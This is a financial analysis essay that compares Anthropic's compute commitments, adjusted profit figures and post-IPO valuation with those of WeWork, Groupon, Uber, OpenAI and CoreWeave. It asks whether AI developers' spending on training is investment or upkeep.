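Reports give very different totals for the compute that Anthropic has agreed to buy.

| Where the figure appeared | Total, $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, September | 518 | Cloud, computing and infrastructure |
| Forlini, October 26 | 542 to 567 | Capacity starting between 2026 and 2031 |
| Tully, October 27 | 630 | Seven contracts for services and equipment |
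| Parekh, October 28 | about 800 | Commitments added up by partner |
| Amendment, November 2 | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases |

The last figure is the best one to use because it is Anthropic's own total, which the October filing had left blank. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The other totals cover fewer contracts, and Anthropic kept signing new ones. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

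Tully found that 70% of his $630 billion total, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't need it. The same percentage may not apply to the larger total.

Like WeWork's leases, these commitments run much longer than most of the company's customer contracts. At the end of September, customers had promised only $13.8 billion of future revenue. But Anthropic doesn't owe the money all at once. It expects to owe $69.8 billion in the first 12 months, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

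The first year looks manageable. Costs other than compute, without the add-backs, were running at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter. Adding the $69.8 billion brings the total to about $88 billion. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so growth of 10% would cover the total.

The years up to 2030 are riskier. If the other costs stay the same, Anthropic will need about $525 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit in September, and its share sale in November raised nearly $80 billion more. Customers would have to pay the remaining $300 billion, or about $71 billion a year.

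That is slightly less than they were paying in October. Anthropic could therefore meet its existing commitments through 2030 without growing, though it would use up its cash. It could not do so if revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there. A fall of that size could happen if a rival's models became clearly better, prices dropped sharply, or Anthropic lost its five largest customers, which provide about 25% of its revenue. The calculation also leaves out new contracts, which Anthropic is likely to sign.

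### Critics and defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the October filing that "Anthropic is profitable." He cited the $3.9 billion of operating cash flow and dismissed the $80 billion loss as an effect of the company's rising value. He also noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which would be impossible if it had really lost $80 billion in six months.

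He was right about the cash, but "profitable" is too strong. Anthropic had a GAAP operating loss in the first half as a whole and another in the third quarter. The second quarter is the only one in 2025 or 2026 in which it made a GAAP operating profit.

Mowshowitz defended Anthropic against people who accused it of hiding its third-quarter results. He argued that 26 days was too short to prepare results to the standard a prospectus requires, and he expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic published them five days after his post.

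Zitron was right to focus on compute costs. They rose 78% in the third quarter, while revenue rose 47%, so the second quarter was a poor guide to what Anthropic would pay for compute as it grew. But the filing contradicts any suggestion that the second-quarter profit existed only under private definitions, although that quarter's accounts were unaudited.

In a Register article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), Brandon Vigliarolo predicted that the commitments would make Anthropic burn through enormous amounts of cash. That may still happen, but it had not started by September.

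### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

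At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 150 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating income. In August, Fortune (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like the average Nasdaq 100 company. The third-quarter adjusted figure comes to $10 billion a year and the GAAP figure is a loss, so buyers at $83 were paying for future growth that neither figure measures.

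## Where the comparison with WeWork holds and where it fails

The journalist Shira Ovide has linked AI companies' earnings before training costs to the measures that Groupon and WeWork used. Zaruko (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both shown investors one profit figure with training costs and one without. Zaruko called this the most revealing detail in the companies' leaked accounts.

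Reporting both figures isn't misleading in itself. WeWork's bond documents disclosed its $933 million loss as well as its $233 million profit. The problem is giving only the better figure, as Altman did when he told reporters that OpenAI would be very profitable without training costs.

Poleg's *Is OpenAI the New WeWork?* compared the businesses rather than their accounts. Poleg recalled that WeWork took long leases and sold short ones, and that Neumann expected the company to cut its spending once it was dominant. Poleg thought Altman was telling a similar story, but concluded that OpenAI was not the new WeWork because it was "currently much worse". Its models go out of date faster than WeWork's offices did, and its users can leave more easily. He still gave OpenAI a small chance of becoming a much better investment, since research can produce a breakthrough.

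In Not Boring's *Bad Analogies*, Packy McCormick warned against judging AI companies by comparisons like these. He had worked for six years in WeWork's industry, where people defended its losses by pointing out that Amazon had lost money too. He thinks a comparison is only a starting point, and that losses alone don't make AI developers bad businesses.

McCormick's company often bid against WeWork for the same space. He recalls that WeWork paid so much for some spaces that they would not have been profitable even under the most optimistic revenue forecast. It also paid brokers a full year's revenue for each customer they brought in. These spaces may have been the worst cases, since he remembers the ones where WeWork outbid him. Across the company, open buildings had a 10% margin in 2019 after the full cost of their leases, but that margin probably excluded brokers' commissions because they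 were counted as a selling cost.

### The five companies side by side

The table uses each company's best-known adjusted profit. For OpenAI, that is Altman's claim about profit without training.

| | WeWork | Groupon | Uber | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs left out | Marketing, expansion, head office, rent not yet due | Online marketing | Head office, research, new projects | Training | Stock-based compensation, matched donations |
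| Size compared with revenue | At least 66% (2017) | 50% (first half of 2011) | About 25% (2018) | 81% to 147% (2025) | 16% (first nine months of 2026) |
| Does it recur? | Yes | Yes, but Groupon cut it | Partly | Yes | Compensation does; donations may |
| Would revenue survive without it? | Partly | For about a year | Yes | Probably not for long | Only if employees accepted less pay |
| Fixed commitments | $47 billion of rent (June 2019) | Small | Small | Large compute contracts | $895 billion, mostly compute |
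| Outcome so far | Bankrupt in 2023 | Profit in 2012, then decline | Operating profit in 2023 | $28 billion adjusted loss in nine months of 2026 | One quarter of GAAP operating profit in 2026 |

OpenAI doesn't publish its training costs separately. The lower figure includes only its research payments to Microsoft, and the higher one includes all its research and development spending.

Anthropic leaves out much less than the others because its adjusted profit includes training costs. Only its reported 80% margin excludes them, so critics who compare Anthropic with WeWork should say which figure they mean.

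Anthropic also sold its shares, which WeWork couldn't do. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a lower value than the $1.5 trillion implied by the sale price, even though the shares had risen. The $1.3 trillion figure probably leaves out some shares, such as those employees have yet to receive.

Investors disliked Neumann's control of WeWork, but founder control didn't prevent Anthropic's share sale. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, through a single share with no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the board, which is a limit on the founders' power that Neumann didn't face.

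### Would customers stay if the spending stopped?

Uber's customers kept ordering rides after it cut costs by giving away its self-driving unit and its scooters. Groupon's customers also seemed to stay at first but left later, so one good year after a cut is weak evidence that customers will stay. WeWork wasn't a fair test, because the pandemic emptied its buildings soon after it started cutting.

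An AI company that stopped training would probably lose customers faster than any of these three. Amodei himself said that a company serving only its current models would fall behind. Poleg pointed out that switching from ChatGPT to Claude is much easier than moving from WeWork to an ordinary office lease. Epoch AI suggested that switching could become harder if models learned continually from their users, since a customer who left would lose what the model had learned.

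Epoch AI also gave Uber as the classic example of a company that lost money for years and then succeeded. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. (It did have a net profit in 2018, but only because of one-off gains.)

McCormick answered that Uber faced weaker competition and came out of its years of losses able to raise prices. The AI developers have strong competitors with nearly the same strategy. He exaggerated Uber's spending when he said it burned $9.1 billion in 2022, since its operating loss that year was $1.8 billion. But his point about competition is a good reason to doubt that an AI company could simply stop paying for growth, as Uber did.

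### Does revenue cover the cost of serving customers?

In the first half of 2019, payments from WeWork's members did not cover the cost of its space once furniture and unopened buildings are included. Uber's contribution margin was also negative at about that time, but its rides soon earned enough to cover head-office costs.

In 2025, OpenAI's customers paid enough to cover the cost of all its inference, including inference for free users, but slightly less than it needed to cover its sales staff and head office too.

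McCormick quoted research suggesting that Anthropic makes money on average subscribers and loses it on heavy ones. The research came from Claude, Anthropic's own model, so it is weak evidence. Losses on heavy subscribers are still plausible, because one subscriber can use many times as much computing as another for the same flat price, whereas a WeWork member could sit at only one desk.

Prof G Media doubted Anthropic's projected second-quarter profit for a different reason. It argued that the projection relied on two months in which SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, charged the company much less than usual for compute.

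Before the discount, the price is $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. A 39% discount for two months would have saved Anthropic $974 million, as much as its operating profit for the quarter.

The third quarter was a better test, because by then Anthropic should have been paying SpaceX in full. It also bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. Excluding matched donations, which are unrelated to serving customers, it still made an operating profit of 8% of revenue after paying for training. WeWork never came close to that, which is the biggest difference between the two companies' results.

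### Is the excluded cost shrinking compared with revenue?

A company can grow out of its losses if the costs it leaves out of its adjusted profit rise more slowly than its revenue. The table shows those costs as a share of revenue. It excludes Uber because Uber stopped reporting the measure in the same form.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| WeWork, company-wide costs | 61% (2018) | 61% (2019) |
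| Groupon, online marketing | 50% (first half of 2011) | 28% (third quarter of 2011) |
| OpenAI, research and development | 211% (2024) | 147% (2025) |
| OpenAI, planned training | 107% (2026) | 105% (2027) |
| Anthropic, training | 91% (2025) | About 38% (third quarter of 2026) |

WeWork made no progress by this measure in 2019. OpenAI made some in 2025, but its plans from early 2026 show almost none between this year and next.

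Anthropic's improvement looks large. The 2025 figure compares $4.1 billion of training costs with the $4.5 billion of revenue that Prof G Media reported. The 2026 figure is rougher because it assumes that the 80% margin still applied and counts all compute not used to serve customers as training.

Some of that improvement may be temporary. Amodei had deliberately ordered less compute than Anthropic might need, and the company ran short. Training may have taken a smaller share of revenue because Anthropic couldn't get enough chips. If so, that share may rise as new data centers open.

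Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, nearly all of it for compute. In the third quarter, compute took 58% of revenue. To keep compute at that share, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those 12 months, 50% more than the $80 billion in annualized revenue that Sacra estimated for October.

### Are future payments fixed while revenue is not?

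The comparison with WeWork holds best for the gap between what each company has promised to pay and what its customers have promised to pay it. In 2019 WeWork had committed $47 billion to landlords, against $4 billion committed by its members. Anthropic has committed $895 billion to suppliers, against $13.8 billion committed by its customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments.

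These totals cover many years of payments, but the two companies also look alike over a single year. WeWork owed rent equal to 82% of its revenue in 2020. Anthropic's payments for the next 12 months are 87% of its October sales rate.

Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than WeWork's, at 47% in one quarter. But WeWork's revenue also grew fast until 2020, when growth nearly stopped.

Much of Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, because customers who pay by use can cut their spending the next day. WeWork's members usually had to give a month's notice. According to a description quoted in Zitron's *Annualized Enron Rate* (2026), Anthropic calculates its annual sales rate by scaling the last 28 days of pay-by-use sales up to a year and adding subscriptions. Zitron objected that usage isn't recurring revenue. He went too far in saying that such figures have no value to outsiders, since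 they show recent sales.

Some of the customers may be financially fragile too. A reader of Obsolete noted that companies such as Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other developers' models, lose a lot of money themselves. If their investors stopped covering those losses, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose sales.

#### Compute that Anthropic has already ordered

These commitments also make profit before training a poor guide to what Anthropic would earn if it stopped training. If its revenue stayed at $80 billion for a year, with an 80% margin, the compute to serve customers would cost $16 billion. Tully found that 70% of the contracts he counted were non-cancellable. If the same share of next year's payments is non-cancellable, Anthropic must pay about $49 billion whether or not it trains anything.

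| $ billion, one year | Profit before training | If Anthropic stopped training |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80 | 80 |
| Compute | −16 | −49 |
| Other costs, without add-backs | −18 | −18 |
| **Left over** | 46 | 13 |

The $33 billion difference is compute that Anthropic would have to pay for without using. In late 2026 it could probably have rented this compute to other companies. But if it had stopped training because demand for AI was falling, other companies would have had spare compute too. WeWork had the same problem in 2020, when few tenants wanted the offices it was trying to leave.

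WeWork could stop its growth spending more easily than an AI company can stop its training spending, because most of WeWork's marketing and expansion costs weren't under long contracts. Its leases were, but community-adjusted EBITDA at least counted the rent that was due. A profit measure that leaves out training costs also leaves out payments the AI company can't avoid.

#### Ways out of the contracts

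WeWork and Anthropic could both get out of their commitments more easily than the totals suggest. WeWork could abandon a building's lease at limited cost to the parent company. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth $15 billion a year, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. That protects Anthropic if sales fall, but SpaceX could also withdraw the compute when Anthropic needs it.

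Unlike most of WeWork's landlords, the AI companies' biggest suppliers are also their shareholders, so they have a reason to accept later or smaller payments rather than force the companies into bankruptcy. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculated that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and own shares in it.

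An AI company's funding is still at risk when it comes from a few suppliers that also own its shares. If the company couldn't pay them, they would lose sales as well as the value of their shares, and they might be less able to help just when it needed them.

### Is training an investment or upkeep?

There is a good case for treating training as an investment in a new product, as Amodei does. A finished model can serve any number of customers, so a company doesn't need to train a second one to double its sales, whereas WeWork had to rent and furnish another desk for every member it added.

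The growth in sales is also hard to explain if training only keeps existing customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, Nolan reported. Most of those sales came from new customers or from existing ones who found more uses for better models.

Poleg added that a breakthrough in AI research might lower costs in every industry that relies on software, whereas WeWork's spending could never have made land or construction cheaper. He thought such a breakthrough was unlikely, and that Google or Anthropic might make it before OpenAI did.

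One argument for treating training as upkeep is that models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI compared the best models to infrastructure that loses value fast, whose owner has to earn back the cost before something better replaces it. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, and free alternatives catch up in about the same time.

A hotel replaces its carpets every few years mainly so that it can keep charging the same price. On this view, much of AI companies' spending on new models serves the same purpose.

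The same training run can both keep existing customers and support growth, so a company's underlying profit depends on how much it would have to spend on training to keep its revenue steady. Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue and spends $6 billion on training and $5 billion on everything else, so it loses $1 billion a year. If $2 billion of training would be enough to keep its customers, it could choose to earn $3 billion a year, and the other $4 billion is an investment in growth. If it needs $5 billion of training just to keep its customers, it could only break even, although its profit before training is $5 billion in both cases.

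No AI company has published an estimate like this. It would be hard to check without cutting the training budget, and it depends on what competitors do. If all the developers cut their budgets together, each could keep its customers with less training, but a company that cut alone would fall behind. WeWork could put off replacing its furniture for a year, but OpenAI would risk losing customers if it put off its next model while Google was training one.

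Even a low estimate of upkeep leaves OpenAI with a large loss in 2025. If it could have kept its customers while spending $7.8 billion on research, as it did in 2024, it would have lost $9.5 billion instead of $20.9 billion. Upkeep probably cost more than that, because OpenAI's competitors were spending more than they had the year before.

Whether training is investment or upkeep matters less to Anthropic's current results, because in the second and third quarters its customers paid for all its costs, including training, except the donations. It matters a great deal to forecasts. When growth slows, profits could rise sharply if most training is investment, but would rise much less if most of it is upkeep.

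### Overhead and the product itself

Most of the cash costs that WeWork left out, by dollar amount, were for overhead and selling. Training makes the product that AI companies sell, so leaving its cost out of a measure of profit is harder to justify, even though the spending itself is easier to defend.

WeWork's buildings could have kept operating for years with a much smaller head office, so it was reasonable to ask what they earned before head-office costs. Asking what OpenAI would earn without the cost of training is less useful, because if it stopped training, its current models would soon be out of date and it would have little else to sell. A carmaker's profit before the cost of designing cars would be of limited use for the same reason.

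There is a clearer reason to expect a return from spending on a better AI model than from WeWork's spending on a bigger head office, which did nothing for its members. A better model can attract new customers and persuade existing ones to pay more.

The rent adjustment is the closest parallel in WeWork's accounts to leaving out the cost of training AI models. Rent was part of what members were paying for, and most of the profit WeWork reported for its buildings in 2017 came from postponing some of it. Critics of profit before training would have a better argument if they cited the rent adjustment rather than the exclusion of marketing and head office costs.

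### CoreWeave and ordinary EBITDA

CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and its biggest costs are the depreciation of those chips and the interest on the money it borrowed to buy them. Ordinary EBITDA already excludes both, so CoreWeave doesn't need to invent a measure like WeWork's to leave them out.

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its net interest expense was $846 million, about four times its operating income, and it lost $709 million. Its EBITDA would be roughly its operating income plus depreciation, which leaves out the interest expense.

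CoreWeave's depreciation must be large. The company planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and other assets in 2026. If it spread $38 billion evenly over six years, depreciation would be $6.3 billion a year, or nearly half of the revenue it expected for 2026. If better chips made the equipment worthless after four years, depreciation would be $9.5 billion a year, but EBITDA would be the same because it leaves out depreciation.

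CoreWeave also needs cash to cover its spending. International Business Times' *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) combined CoreWeave's second-quarter results with the latest quarterly results of Applied Digital, another data-center company. Their operations brought in $743 million, less than 9% of the $8.5 billion they spent on property and equipment. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured borrowing for the time being, and quotes an analyst who called it "a structurally challenged business".

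CoreWeave is safer than WeWork in one important way, because its customers, like CoreWeave itself, have made long commitments. It expects about $132.5 billion of revenue from contracts it has already signed, ten times its revenue forecast for 2026. But it has to build the data centers on time to collect that revenue, and some of those customers are AI developers that are still losing money.
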